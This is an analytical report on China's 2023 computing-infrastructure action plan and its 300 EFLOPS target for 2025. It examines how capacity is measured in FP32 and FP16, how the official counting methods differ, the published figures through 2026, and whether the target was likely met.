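# China's 2023 computing-infrastructure plan and its target of 300 EFLOPS by 2025

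## What the 2023 plan promised and where its target came from

Six central bodies in China, led by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), set a national goal for computing capacity in the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), dated 8 October 2023 and hereafter the 2023 plan. The goal was more than 300 EFLOPS by 2025, with 35% of it "intelligent" computing, the official Chinese term for AI computing. EFLOPS measures how many calculations machines can perform each second. According to Xinhua's *China unveils action plan for computing power infrastructure development* (2023), MIIT had put the country's capacity at 197 EFLOPS in August 2023, so the goal meant increasing capacity by about half.

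MIIT issued the plan jointly with the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission (in effect the country's internet regulator), the Ministry of Education, the National Health Commission, the People's Bank of China, and the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission, which oversees companies owned by the central government. The mix fits the plan, which covers data centres as well as computing in schools, hospitals and banks.

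### What force an action plan has

An action plan is a policy statement, not a law. The 2023 plan contains no penalties, budget or quotas for provinces or companies, and in many clauses the issuers only "encourage", "support" or "explore". It lists government investment funds, bank credit, green bonds and property investment trusts as sources of finance. In one of the firmer clauses of the Chinese text, *算力基础设施高质量发展行动计划*, the issuers ask for stricter justification of new projects in regions where fewer than half of the data centres' server racks are in use.

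Much of the plan's effect comes through later documents. Shenzhen's government wrote *深圳市算力基础设施高质量发展行动计划*, a local plan for 2024 and 2025 with the city's own targets, to carry out the national one. MIIT later cited the 2023 plan as a basis for *算力互联互通行动计划*, a programme to link up public computing resources. The plan also has an effect through subsidies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated a follow-up notice that lists 22 computing technologies for development by 2026 and invites companies and institutes to apply for government support.

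The 2023 plan describes the builders of this capacity broadly, as "various market entities", and encourages research institutes and leading energy companies to build facilities for their own needs. MIIT had been more specific about data centres in 2021, when it named telecom operators, independent data-centre companies and internet companies. The trade journalist 宋 (2023), in *数字基建加速推进 央企争做算力基础设施建设“主力军”*, described the state-owned telecom operators as core builders of the national computing hubs. Their cloud revenue grew by between 36% and 80% year on year in the first half of 2023, reaching 45.9 billion yuan at China Telecom, 42.2 billion at China Mobile and 25.5 billion at China Unicom. The article also gives much of its space to China Electronics Cloud, another state-owned company, and quotes one of the company's vice-presidents at length, so the article's picture of central state firms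 as the "main force" partly reflects that company's view of itself.

### The unit and the three kinds of computing

A floating-point operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. One EFLOPS (exaflops) is a billion billion (10^18) such operations per second. MIIT estimates that this equals the output of about 2 million ordinary laptops, so 300 EFLOPS would equal about 600 million. The total measures what the machines could do in theory, so an idle server adds as much to it as a busy one.

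MIIT's formula for the total adds three kinds of computing capacity. General-purpose computing is the capacity of ordinary servers built on central processors (CPUs), which run most websites and databases. Intelligent computing is the capacity of accelerators, chips specialised for AI, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Huawei's Ascend. Supercomputing is the capacity of large scientific machines.

The sum is harder to interpret than it looks because computers can store numbers in formats of different lengths. FP64 uses 64 bits per number, FP32 uses 32 and FP16 uses 16. Shorter formats are less precise, but the same chip performs more operations per second in them. Scientific simulation often needs FP64, while FP16 is enough for much AI work. The 2023 plan gives its targets in EFLOPS without specifying a format. Shenzhen's planners did specify formats: 14 EFLOPS of general-purpose computing in FP32,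 25 of intelligent computing in FP16 and 2 of supercomputing in FP64. Those figures don't add up to a meaningful total unless they are first converted to a common format.

### Where the 300 came from

MIIT first set a target in units of computing power in July 2021, in a three-year plan for data centres. Before that, the usual measure was the number of racks, the cabinets that hold servers. In *构建以新型数据中心为核心的智能算力生态体系* (2021), an official explanation of the plan, MIIT argued that racks no longer measured the industry's development well, just as a country's electrification is judged by the power it generates rather than by its number of power stations. But EFLOPS measures what servers could do, so the closer parallel is the power stations' installed capacity. The July 2021 plan also set a goal for use, an average of more than 60% of racks occupied by the end of 2023. The indicator table of the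 2023 plan has no such goal.

MIIT first aimed for more than 120 EFLOPS by the end of 2021 and more than 200 by the end of 2023. 杨 reported the 2021 target at the time in *新型数据中心建设强调提高算力与绿色发展*.

In November 2021 MIIT's five-year plan for the communications industry, *“十四五”信息通信行业发展规划*, extended the ministry's computing-power target to 2025. One of the plan's 20 indicators is the computing power of data centres, which was to grow 27% a year, from 90 EFLOPS in 2020 to 300 in 2025. MIIT labelled this indicator "expected" rather than "binding". Only two of the 20 were binding, and both concerned customer service (user satisfaction and the prompt handling of complaints).

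The 300 EFLOPS target is therefore almost two years older than the plan that made it well known. It also predates the US controls on advanced chips of October 2022 and the release of OpenAI's ChatGPT that November. Much of the foreign coverage gave a different impression. Reuters' *China targets 50% growth in computing power in race against US* (2023) presented the goal in the context of the US-China rivalry in chips and AI. The German research institute MERICS was more careful. In *Computing power infrastructure + Civil aviation + Industrial & IT data security*, it noted that the figure "is not new" and traced it to the five-year plan. It also called US export controls a big driver of China's wider effort to build and connect computing hubs. That may be right about the effort, but the 2022 controls cannot explain a total that MIIT had set a year earlier.

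The five-year plan's indicator table contains no AI share. The nearest forerunner of the 35% target is in the July 2021 plan, in which MIIT wanted 10% of capacity to be "high-performance" by the end of 2023. *名词解释*, a glossary of data-centre terms on the Beijing city government's website, divides computing power into general-purpose capacity, typified by CPUs, and high-performance capacity, typified by GPUs. On that reading, MIIT's 2021 aim was about 20 EFLOPS of GPU-type capacity by the end of 2023, while the 2023 plan's AI milestone for the same date works out at 55 EFLOPS. The categories do not match exactly, and part of the increase may come from how officials rate a GPU. Even so, the issuers appear to have kept the old total and changed the planned mix of capacity.

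### The yearly milestones

The 2023 plan also added yearly targets, which the five-year plan lacked. The implied AI capacity in the table is the total multiplied by the AI share; the other figures come from MIIT.

| Year | Total (EFLOPS) | AI share | Implied AI capacity (EFLOPS) | Intelligent computing centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 220 | 25% | 55 | 30 |
| 2024 | 260 | 30% | 78 | 40 |
| 2025 | 300 | 35% | 105 | 50 |

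These totals use the infrastructure count, the official total for computing centres in use. MIIT's baseline for the end of 2022 was 180 EFLOPS, according to Xinhua's *China makes solid progress in developing computing power* (2023). This matches the infrastructure count in *中国算力发展指数白皮书* (2023), published by MIIT's think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). CAICT's equipment count, which adds up the servers and accelerators shipped over six years, was 302 EFLOPS for 2022. On that count China had passed 300 before MIIT and its partners issued the plan, so the target makes sense only on the infrastructure count.

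### How demanding the target was

On the infrastructure count, capacity stood at 197 EFLOPS at the end of June 2023, as Zhong (2023), in *Green Plan to Boost Computing Power*, reported. Going from there to 300 is a rise of 52%, in line with the "more than 50%" in the Reuters report. But the rise had two and a half years to happen in, and the yearly rate is much less striking:

(300 / 197)^(1/2.5) − 1 ≈ 18% a year

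Capacity had been growing faster in percentage terms than the plan required. Infrastructure capacity was 140 EFLOPS in 2021, according to an earlier CAICT white paper translated by CSET, so the rise to 180 in 2022 was 29%. Xinhua, citing official data, also reported growth of nearly 30% a year. At 29% a year from the end of 2022, China would have reached 300 EFLOPS around the start of 2025 and about 380 by the end of that year. The plan's milestones require only another 40 EFLOPS each year, the same amount China added in 2022.

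Under the five-year plan, steady growth of 27% a year would have raised capacity from 90 EFLOPS in 2020 to about 146 by the end of 2022 and 185 by the end of 2023. Capacity had already reached 180 EFLOPS by the end of 2022, so the industry was nearly a year ahead of schedule, assuming the 2020 figure was counted the same way. The six bodies kept the 2025 target at 300 EFLOPS.

Between the end of 2022 and June 2023, however, capacity rose from 180 to 197 EFLOPS. That is about 20% a year, barely above the rate the target required, and capacity had to grow faster in the second half of the year to reach the 2023 milestone of 220 EFLOPS. The slower growth may have been temporary, since six months is a short period and large sites open one at a time, but it is a reason not to call the target effortless.

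The target for AI's share was more demanding. Implied AI capacity had to grow from 55 to 105 EFLOPS in the two years after 2023, or 38% a year, while everything else had to grow by less than 9% a year. AI would supply 50 of the 80 EFLOPS added in those years. This too seemed within reach. CAICT reported that AI capacity grew 72% in 2022, although it used the equipment count, so the rates are not directly comparable. It also counted 25 intelligent computing centres in operation at the end of 2022 and more than 20 under construction, which together made up most of the 50 due by 2025.

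### Storage, networks, siting and domestic chips

The 2023 plan treats computing as part of a system that also stores and moves data. Its storage target for 2025 was more than 1,800 exabytes (an exabyte is roughly a billion gigabytes), up from a milestone of 1,200 for 2023. "Advanced" storage, such as fast flash drives, was to make up over 30% of that capacity. Key industries were to have backups of all their core and important data.

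The plan's network targets mainly concerned delay. Signals between the data-centre clusters of different national hubs should take no more than 1.5 times the theoretical minimum, which depends on distance and the speed of light in fibre. The limit was 5 milliseconds between important facilities within a hub and 1 millisecond within a city. The plan also set a target of high-capacity optical connections at 80% of key sites, including government offices, banks, large hospitals and universities.

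These limits matter because China wants its western provinces, where land and electricity are cheaper, to process data from the richer coast. In 2022 the government launched a project to do this through eight national computing hubs and ten data-centre clusters. The 2023 plan keeps that layout. The hubs around Beijing, the Yangtze River Delta, the Guangdong–Hong Kong–Macao area and Chengdu–Chongqing were to build "in an orderly manner" to serve their regions. Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia were to go on building clusters while making better use of what they had. The issuers wanted new intelligent computing centres mainly in the western hubs and in places with an established AI industry.

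The wording on chips is softer than might be expected a year after the first US controls. The issuers call for the gradual development of "independently controllable" solutions and encourage builders to use "secure and trustworthy" hardware and software. They name CPUs, GPUs, operating systems and storage as products for pilot testing, and they want domestic components in flash storage. But MIIT set no minimum share for Chinese chips, and none of the eight indicators in its table concerns the origin of the equipment, so Nvidia accelerators would count towards the 300 EFLOPS in the same way as Ascend chips.

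The target for total computing power did not change again. In May 2025, the National Data Administration, a newer agency that coordinates data policy, issued its own work plan for the year. *不断壮大数字领域新质生产力* (王, 2025) reported that the goal for the end of 2025 was still more than 300 EFLOPS.

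## How the capacity is counted

MIIT's formula for the national total adds general-purpose, intelligent and supercomputing capacity, but the 2023 plan does not specify a number format for any of them. The choice of format can change an accelerator's contribution more than tenfold. The plan also treats measurement as unfinished work, since one of its tasks is to explore standards for it.

### The format behind the total

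The capacity appears to be counted in FP32. The National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025) gives the infrastructure count as 280 EFLOPS at the end of 2024 and labels it FP32. CAICT's *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书（2024年）* (2025), an annual "blue book" on computing power, uses the same label for MIIT's figure of 230 EFLOPS at the end of 2023. The older data-centre glossary on Beijing's website also expresses a centre's capacity in FP32 in its formula for energy efficiency.

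A comparison in the plan's glossary is consistent with counting capacity in FP32 (32-bit) operations. MIIT equates 1 EFLOPS with 500,000 mainstream server CPUs, or 2 teraflops (2 trillion floating-point operations per second) per CPU. A 16-core CPU running at 2 GHz, with each core performing 64 FP32 operations per clock cycle, reaches almost exactly that speed. It would reach half that speed in FP64, but a larger CPU could reach 2 teraflops in FP64, so the comparison doesn't settle which precision the plan uses.

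The glossary's supercomputer comparison is stronger evidence that capacity is counted in FP32. MIIT also equates 1 EFLOPS with five Tianhe-2A machines, or 200 petaflops each (a petaflops is a thousandth of an EFLOPS). TOP500, the standard ranking of supercomputers, gives Tianhe-2A a theoretical peak of about 101 petaflops in FP64. The two figures agree only if MIIT's is in FP32 and the machine runs about twice as fast at that precision, as processors of its kind usually do. Both comparisons go back at least to CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021), so the "mainstream" CPU in the other comparison dates from 2021 or earlier.

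The total is labelled FP32, but MIIT's glossary gives no rule for converting figures measured in other formats. Chipmakers usually advertise AI accelerators by their performance in FP16 or shorter formats, and supercomputer rankings use FP64. Two of the three terms in the total, AI and supercomputing capacity, therefore have to be converted before they are added.

### The survey and the registry

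The infrastructure count covers computing centres in use, and its most likely source is a survey that MIIT runs through local governments. In Shanghai, for example, the Commission of Economy and Informatization (2022) surveyed data centres with more than 100 "standard racks", each equal to 2.5 kW of power, in February 2022. Companies filled in separate forms, electronically and on stamped paper, for centres in use, under construction and planned, and for small "edge" sites close to users. The commission kept the threshold and the four forms in its January 2024 notice, which cited the 2023 plan as one basis for the survey.

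A year later the survey moved online. On MIIT's orders, the Shanghai commission (2025) told operators to register each centre above the threshold on the China Computing Power Platform and update its data within a week. Some provinces have their own branches of the platform. Huanqiu's *中国算力平台(河南)将在2024中国算力大会上正式开通* (2024) reported that Henan's branch held information on 84 centres before its official launch.

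The threshold depends on electrical power, not computing capacity. A hundred standard racks amount to 250 kW. Nvidia's eight-accelerator A100 server draws up to 6.5 kW, so a site with about 300 such accelerators could stay below the threshold. Many ordinary company server rooms would too.

In April 2025 Shanghai carried out a further survey, ordered by MIIT, the National Data Administration and the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency. It covered general-purpose and intelligent computing but not supercomputing. The city asked telecom operators, cloud companies and infrastructure firms for their capacity as of midnight on 31 March, along with investment, number of chips, the domestic share of those chips, racks, the share of equipment space in use, and energy data. The 2023 plan had set no target for the domestic share of chips.

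The commission relies mainly on liability to keep the figures accurate. Companies bear primary responsibility for their figures and in principle cannot change them after submission, and the commission promised to trace errors and hold people to account. The notice mentions no site inspections or performance tests. Officials could use chip numbers to compare a company's stated capacity with the chipmakers' ratings, but outsiders cannot repeat the comparison because the commission barred companies from disclosing survey data to anyone. The notices also do not explain how officials turn the entries into a national total.

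### The equipment count

CAICT's larger estimate starts from sales instead of sites. For both ordinary and AI servers the formula is:

capacity = sum over the last six years of (units shipped in a year × average capacity per unit that year)

The 2021 white paper explains that six years of shipments approximate the machines still in service, because servers generally last about that long. CAICT leaves out personal computers, phones and edge devices. It takes shipment figures from market-research firms such as IDC and Gartner, and supercomputing capacity from rankings and manufacturers. For an ordinary server, it multiplies the number of processors by their cores, clock speed and FP32 operations per cycle. The result is the theoretical peak, calculated without testing a running machine.

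CAICT arrived at 435 EFLOPS for 2023 on this count. The last column below divides capacity by shipments.

| Equipment count, 2023 | Capacity (EFLOPS, FP32) | Share | Units shipped over six years | Average per unit (teraflops) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | 140.4 | 32.2% | 21.9 million | 6.4 |
| Intelligent | 289.4 | 66.5% | 1.14 million | 254 |
| Supercomputing | 5.1 | 1.2% | – | – |

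The infrastructure count for the same year was 230 EFLOPS, little more than half the equipment count. Servers outside large data centres do not seem to explain the difference, because the equipment count includes fewer machines. It covers only about 23 million servers, while the blue book cites official statistics of more than 25 million in data centres in use at the end of 2023.

AI computing seems to account for most of the gap. Huanqiu's *算力全球第二,数字中国建设基座更稳固* (2025) gave AI capacity as 90 of the 280 EFLOPS in the infrastructure count at the end of 2024, or 32%. CAICT put AI's share of the equipment count at two thirds at the end of 2023. Without AI, the infrastructure count was 190 EFLOPS in 2024 and the equipment count was about 146 in 2023. These figures are a year apart, but general-purpose capacity on the equipment count grew only 17% in 2023. Another year of growth at that rate would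 leave the equipment count below 190, so it was probably not the larger count outside AI.

The ratio between the counts has also risen with AI's share of shipments. In 2020 the equipment count was 135 EFLOPS, 1.5 times the 90 EFLOPS in MIIT's five-year plan, and AI made up just over 40% of it. By 2023 the ratio was 1.9. Some accelerators may be in unregistered sites or not yet in service, and MIIT and CAICT may rate the same accelerator differently. The published formulas do not show how much each of these factors contributes to the difference between the counts.

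The equipment count passed the 2025 target in 2022 and grew another 44% in 2023. The plan's 35% AI share does not fit this count either, because AI already made up more than 40% of it in 2020.

The equipment count also has weaknesses as a time series. For its global AI estimate, CAICT counted accelerator chips in the 2021 white paper but AI servers in the later blue book. The six-year rule counts a server at its full rating until the end of its sixth year and at zero afterwards, whether or not it is still in use. Even so, CAICT relies on this count to compare provinces. In the 2024 edition, it dropped infrastructure capacity from its provincial index, citing data availability and the indicator's representativeness.

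### What conversion does to the AI share

Nvidia's A100, a widely used AI accelerator released in 2020, shows how much a chip's rated speed depends on the number format. Nvidia rates it at 19.5 teraflops in FP32 and 312 in FP16, a ratio of 16. Halving the number of bits would explain only a factor of about two. The rest comes from special circuits for multiplying matrices, which are counted in the FP16 rating but not in the standard FP32 one. The 312 is the "dense" rating. Nvidia also advertises 624 teraflops for calculations in which the chip can skip certain zeros.

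For 10,000 of these chips the arithmetic is:

FP32: 10,000 × 19.5 teraflops = 0.195 EFLOPS

FP16: 10,000 × 312 teraflops = 3.12 EFLOPS

If a city also has 1 EFLOPS of general-purpose computing in FP32, its AI share depends on how officials record the accelerators' capacity. The middle row uses a rule of thumb, with two FP16 operations counted as one FP32 operation.

| Rating used for the accelerators | AI capacity (EFLOPS) | City total (EFLOPS) | AI share |
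|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 rating | 0.195 | 1.195 | 16% |
| FP16 rating, halved | 1.56 | 2.56 | 61% |
| FP16 rating, unconverted | 3.12 | 4.12 | 76% |

Both of the first two rows could be labelled "converted to FP32". CAICT measures AI capacity in FP16 for its provincial index and converts the national total to FP32, but the blue book does not give the conversion factor. A server with eight A100s would count as 156 teraflops using the chips' FP32 rating and 1,248 using half their FP16 rating. The average AI server in CAICT's figures above has 254 teraflops, which is much closer to the FP32 result. This hints that CAICT used the FP32 rating but does not prove it, because many AI servers hold fewer or weaker chips.

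Shenzhen's split targets for 2025 raise the same problem. They are 14 EFLOPS in FP32, 25 of AI capacity in FP16 and 2 in FP64. They total 41 EFLOPS without conversion, with an AI share of 61%. Halving the FP16 figure and doubling the FP64 one gives 30.5 EFLOPS and an AI share of 41%. Dividing the FP16 figure by 16, the A100's ratio, instead of by 2 lowers the total to about 19.6 EFLOPS and the AI share to 8%. The same planned machines could therefore far exceed the national 35% target for AI share or fall well short of it, depending on the conversion.

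Shenzhen avoided a misleading total by keeping the formats separate. It was also cautious about its three computing targets, labelling them all "expected". But it made its target of 500,000 standard racks "binding", even though MIIT had argued in 2021 that racks were the poorer measure.

Officials have increasingly quoted AI capacity in FP16. In 2025 the Shanghai commission invited AI computing providers to apply for its recommended list if they had at least 1,000 petaflops in the city, or 5,000 nationwide, both in FP16. The National Data Administration used FP16 for its 2025 national AI figure, Xinhua reported, so that figure is not comparable with the FP32 figures for earlier years. But MIIT vice-minister Xiong Jijun gave AI capacity as 788 EFLOPS in August 2025 without stating the format, according to Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025).

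### What peak capacity leaves out

Even with a consistent format, the total measures only how fast the chips could calculate if data always arrived on time, which it often does not. The 80-gigabyte version of the A100 can read about 2 trillion bytes per second from its memory, so it must perform roughly 150 FP16 operations per byte to reach its peak speed. When a language model generates text for a single user, the chip reads nearly all of the model's parameters for each new word or word fragment and performs about two operations on each parameter. An FP16 parameter takes up two bytes, so the chip performs about one operation per byte and runs at less than 1% of its peak speed. Operators raise this figure by serving many users at once, but two chips with the same rating can still differ greatly in useful output if one has slower memory.

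Links between chips matter most in training, when chips constantly exchange results. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告(2025年)* (2025) reports that training a large general model needs a cluster of about 10,000 high-end accelerators with EFLOPS-level capacity. Centres of around 100 petaflops are enough for adapting or running models. Ten of these centres add 1 EFLOPS to the national total, but they cannot easily replace one large cluster for training. Shenzhen's planners acknowledged the problem when they set out to reduce the capacity lost to networks inside data centres.

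Software can further widen the gap between rated and usable capacity. Developers have to adapt a model to each family of chips, and a chip with immature software may run far below its rating. CAICT's blue book calls for common software frameworks so that developers can move large models quickly between platforms, and for large clusters to make up for weaker individual chips and software. The FLOPS total does not reflect these improvements, because neither changes a chip's rated peak.

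Much of the criticism over whether the machines are used comes from official bodies. CAICT found that the load on AI computing centres varied widely, and singled out centres led by local governments or state investment platforms as needing to deliver more value. CAICT's *算力互联网体系架构研究报告(2025年)* (2026) described users as struggling to find computing resources, move work to them and use them well across regions, owners and chip types. Xiong also called for more efficient use when he announced the 788 EFLOPS. In Shanghai, Qiao Xiang and Huang Yiling (2026) reported in *上海智算产业向高质量要生产力* a widely held industry view that growth through capital and scale alone was nearing its limit.

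CAICT defends measuring computing power mainly on economic grounds. It found that each extra point on its provincial index was associated with about 122 billion yuan more in regional output in 2023. This is weak support for the capacity figure, because richer provinces can afford more servers and the index also includes software revenue, IT spending and the size of the digitalised economy, which would rise with output anyway. CAICT also reported that the relationship had weakened since 2022. Its explanations included diminishing returns, a delay of one to three years before new capacity has its full effect, and disappointing demand from new applications.

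MIIT addressed the narrowness of the total by including separate targets for networks and storage in the 2023 plan, but the plan has none for the memory bandwidth of accelerators or the work they perform. A platform that CAICT launched in July 2024 comes closer to measuring availability. According to the financial news service CNFIN's *算力互联公共服务平台发布* (2024), the platform registers and tests computing resources across the country and shows customers how many servers and GPUs a provider has, how well they perform and how much of their capacity is currently in use.

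## What the official figures show

Chinese officials published figures for the country's combined computing capacity up to the end of 2024, and these showed China ahead of the 2023 plan's milestones. From March 2025, they gave national figures mainly for AI capacity alone, in a different number format. China very probably met the 2025 target, but this conclusion is based on an estimate.

### The published series

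The combined totals use the infrastructure count. Liu Yuying (2024), in *智能算力年增速达65% 中国智算中心建设提速*, reported total computing capacity and the AI portion for June 2024. The national data survey, *全国数据资源调查报告（2024年）* (2025), gives both figures for the end of 2024 and AI's share for the end of 2023.

The later figures come from MIIT and the National Data Administration. *Intelligent Computing Leadership, Computing Power Network Collaboration, and Green, Low-Carbon Development* (People's Posts and Telecommunications News, 2025) gives MIIT's figure for March 2025. *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (Xinhua Daily Telegraph, 2026) and a July report by Xinhua (2026) give the 2026 figures. A policy summary, *MIIT sets three year AI+ telecoms plan*, gives the format of the March 2026 figure.

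| Date | Total (EFLOPS) | AI part (EFLOPS) | Stated format | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 180 | – | none | MIIT |
| June 2023 | 197 | about 46 | none | MIIT; Liu Yuying |
| End of 2023 | 230 | about 69 | FP32 | CAICT; national data survey |
| June 2024 | 246 | 76 | none | Liu Yuying |
| End of 2024 | 280 | 90 | FP32 | National Data Administration; national data survey |
| March 2025 | – | 748 | none | People's Posts and Telecommunications News |
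| June 2025 | – | 788 | none | Huanqiu |
| End of 2025 | – | 1,590 | FP16 | National Data Administration |
| March 2026 | – | 1,882 | FP16 | Xinhua Daily Telegraph; *MIIT sets three year AI+ telecoms plan* |
| June 2026 | – | 2,185 | FP16 | Xinhua |

Of the two approximate values, the first is calculated backwards from the reported 65% growth to June 2024, and the second is 30% of 230.

### Ahead of the milestones in 2023 and 2024

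China's total computing capacity exceeded the plan's milestones by 10 EFLOPS in 2023 and 20 EFLOPS in 2024. AI computing made up 30% of capacity in 2023, five percentage points above its milestone, and 32% in 2024, two points above.

The lead narrowed because other computing was also growing quickly. Total capacity rose by 50 EFLOPS in 2024, and AI supplied about 21 of that. Measured in FP32, ordinary servers and supercomputers added more capacity that year than AI did, although AI grew faster in percentage terms and Liu Yuying called it the main driver of growth.

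At the start of 2025, China needed only 20 more EFLOPS to reach 300, after adding 50 in each of the two previous years. For AI capacity to make up 35% of a total of exactly 300 EFLOPS, it had to rise from 90 to 105 EFLOPS.

### The change of basis in 2025

Reported AI capacity rose more than eightfold in three months, from 90 to 748 EFLOPS, and by only 5% in the next three. Construction cannot explain that pattern. The most likely explanation is that officials switched from measuring capacity at FP32 precision to FP16, at which accelerators have much higher ratings.

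The best official evidence for the format of the 2025 figures came a year later. Xinhua labelled MIIT's figure of 2,185 EFLOPS for June 2026 as FP16 and put growth over the year at 177%. That growth rate implies 789 EFLOPS for June 2025 (2,185 ÷ 2.77), almost exactly the 788 that MIIT had announced without specifying a format, so MIIT evidently treats the two figures as one series. The March 2025 figure is only 5% below the June 2025 figure and almost certainly belongs to the same series.

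An outside estimate by the market-research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur also suggests this. It put China's AI capacity at 725.3 EFLOPS in 2024, up 74.1% in a year, as Gu reported. The estimate was already close to 748 EFLOPS when the official figure was still 90.

The 2025 national survey of computing capacity may also have raised the totals by finding sites that earlier counts missed. Its reference date was 31 March, the same date as the 748 EFLOPS figure. The number of racks, which does not depend on number formats, rose from more than 9 million at the end of 2024 to 10.43 million in the first quarter of 2025. That is an increase of up to 16%, compared with only 4% in the second quarter. Officials have not linked the survey to the 748 EFLOPS figure or the rack count.

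People's Posts and Telecommunications News also described the 748 EFLOPS as 35% of the country's total computing power. Taken literally, that implies:

748 / 0.35 ≈ 2,137 EFLOPS in total

2,137 − 748 ≈ 1,389 EFLOPS outside AI

But capacity outside AI was only 190 EFLOPS three months earlier. It could not have grown sevenfold in a quarter, and measuring ordinary processors in a shorter number format would normally no more than double their rating. The 35% probably comes from the old FP32 count. If capacity outside AI was still 190 EFLOPS, a 35% share would mean about 102 EFLOPS of AI capacity and a total of about 292. China would then have already reached the target share by March 2025 and been just short of the 300 EFLOPS target. Alternatively, the newspaper or MIIT may have attached the plan's 35% target to the new number by mistake.

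The same article puts the capacity of the eight national computing hubs at 215.5 EFLOPS in the first quarter of 2025, up from 175 at the end of 2024 in the national data survey. Adding that rise of about 40 to the national total of 280 would take China past 300, but the hub figure fits neither national series, so it cannot show whether China reached the target. AI made up 80.8% of the hubs' capacity, or 174 EFLOPS, which is nearly twice the national FP32 figure for AI three months earlier but less than a quarter of the 748 EFLOPS figure.

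### New machines or wider coverage

AI capacity, measured in FP16, doubled in the second half of 2025, from 788 to 1,590 EFLOPS. Few seem to have expected this. In August, *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (People's Daily, 2025) reported an industry forecast of just over 40% growth for the whole year. IDC and Inspur had forecast 1,037 EFLOPS for 2025, about a third less than the official figure.

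Some of the increase may reflect better reporting. At the August 2025 conference where MIIT announced the 788 EFLOPS figure, officials also marked the connection of ten provincial platforms to the national registration platform. Each new connection could add existing machines to the total. The process continued into 2026, when MIIT announced that it was monitoring computing power nationwide in a coordinated way, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026).

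Counts of very large sites also provide evidence of real construction. Liu Yuying reported that in mid-2024 China Telecom's research institute counted just over ten centres with clusters of more than 10,000 accelerators. The National Data Administration counted 42 clusters of that size at the end of 2025, and TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026) gave 52 facilities for June 2026. The definitions may differ slightly, but a count of very large sites is less likely than a national total to omit existing ones.

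Operators had enough rack space for the increase. The extra 802 EFLOPS equals the combined FP16 rating of about 2.6 million Nvidia A100s, which would draw roughly 2.1 gigawatts in eight-chip servers. Operators' rack capacity rose by 2.88 million standard racks in the same six months, or 7.2 gigawatts at 2.5 kW each. Some of those racks may also be newly reported rather than newly built.

Growth in other quarters gives a rough range for how much of the 802 EFLOPS came from new machines. AI capacity rose by 292 EFLOPS in the first quarter of 2026 and 303 in the second. New machines would account for about 600 EFLOPS, or three quarters, if companies were already building at that pace in mid-2025, but only a tenth if they were still adding 40 EFLOPS a quarter, as in spring 2025. The higher figure seems more plausible, because a one-off gain from better reporting should fade and growth did not.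 But reporting was still improving in 2026, so the later growth may not all be new hardware either.

Officials also disagree about current AI capacity. Hu Jianbo, director of the National Institute of Data Development, put it at 2,400 EFLOPS at the end of June 2026, according to the Internet Info Agency (2026). That is 10% above MIIT's figure for the same date, a difference equal to about two months of growth.

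### Whether China met the target

Officials do not appear to have published a combined national total for the end of 2025. The summary of the National Data Administration's annual report gives only AI capacity, as does Liu Yuanyuan's account of the 2025 data survey, *2025年我国数据生产总量占全球超27%* (2026). Some provinces still publish both a combined total and an AI figure. The Jiangsu provincial government's *Jiangsu’s Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) reported 88.29 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, of which 65.51 was AI. It did not specify the number format, but the 74% AI share suggests that Jiangsu may have added FP16 and FP32 figures together.

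A national estimate on the old basis has to start from the end of 2024. It assumes that AI capacity in FP32 grew in proportion to the FP16 series from March to December 2025, and that everything else stayed at 190 EFLOPS:

AI capacity: 90 × (1,590 / 748) ≈ 191 EFLOPS

Total: 191 + 190 = 381 EFLOPS

AI share: 191 / 381 ≈ 50%

On this estimate, China easily passed both targets. The estimate is slightly low because it leaves out AI growth in the first quarter of 2025, but it could be much too high for two reasons. Wider coverage could have inflated the FP16 series, and newer chips may have less FP32 capacity relative to FP16 than older ones. The switch from 90 EFLOPS in FP32 to 748 in FP16 implies an average ratio of about 8, while the A100's ratio is 16. The table shows the results under these possibilities, with non-AI capacity kept at 190 EFLOPS.

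| Assumption about AI growth in 2025 | AI capacity (EFLOPS, FP32) | Total (EFLOPS, FP32) | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the FP16 series | 191 | 381 | 50% |
| New capacity has the A100's ratio of 16 | 143 | 333 | 43% |
| 43%, as IDC and Inspur forecast | 129 | 319 | 40% |
| Ratio of 16, and half the rise is wider coverage | 116 | 306 | 38% |

China meets both targets in every row, though only narrowly in the last. If other capacity had stayed the same, 22% growth in AI capacity would have brought the total to 300 EFLOPS, and AI would have made up 37% of it.

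China would miss the target only if AI capacity grew even more slowly or other capacity fell. Other capacity could fall, since Liu Yuanyuan reported that AI machines were replacing general-purpose ones faster in 2025. But it had grown by about 18% in 2024, and in the main estimate it would have to shrink by more than 40% to bring the total below 300 EFLOPS.

The 300 EFLOPS target belongs to the old series, which almost certainly used FP32, so the figure of 1,590 does not mean the target was met five times over.

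The storage target of 1,800 exabytes is easier to check. MIIT reported more than 1,680 exabytes in June 2025, and China Daily gave 2,021 for June 2026, so China probably passed 1,800 around the end of 2025. The result was closer for advanced storage, which was meant to exceed 30% of the total. MIIT's figure of 540 exabytes for the end of 2025 is exactly 30% of 1,800, and a smaller share of any higher total.

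### How much of the capacity is in use

Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) put the "overall utilization rate" of computing facilities at 71.4% in June 2026, well above MIIT's earlier goal of 60%. Xinhua's domestic report uses the term *shangjialü* (上架率), which means the share of rack space that holds equipment. The rate therefore does not measure how much the accelerators are used.

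Industry figures had warned about idle machines for some time. Liu Yuying reported that at a conference in September 2024, Yu Yingtao, chief executive of the equipment maker H3C, urged local governments to calculate demand properly so that computing power would not sit idle. Guo Liang, a chief engineer at CAICT, warned that building "moderately ahead" of demand did not mean building blindly, and that a centre with no role in local industry did little for the local economy.

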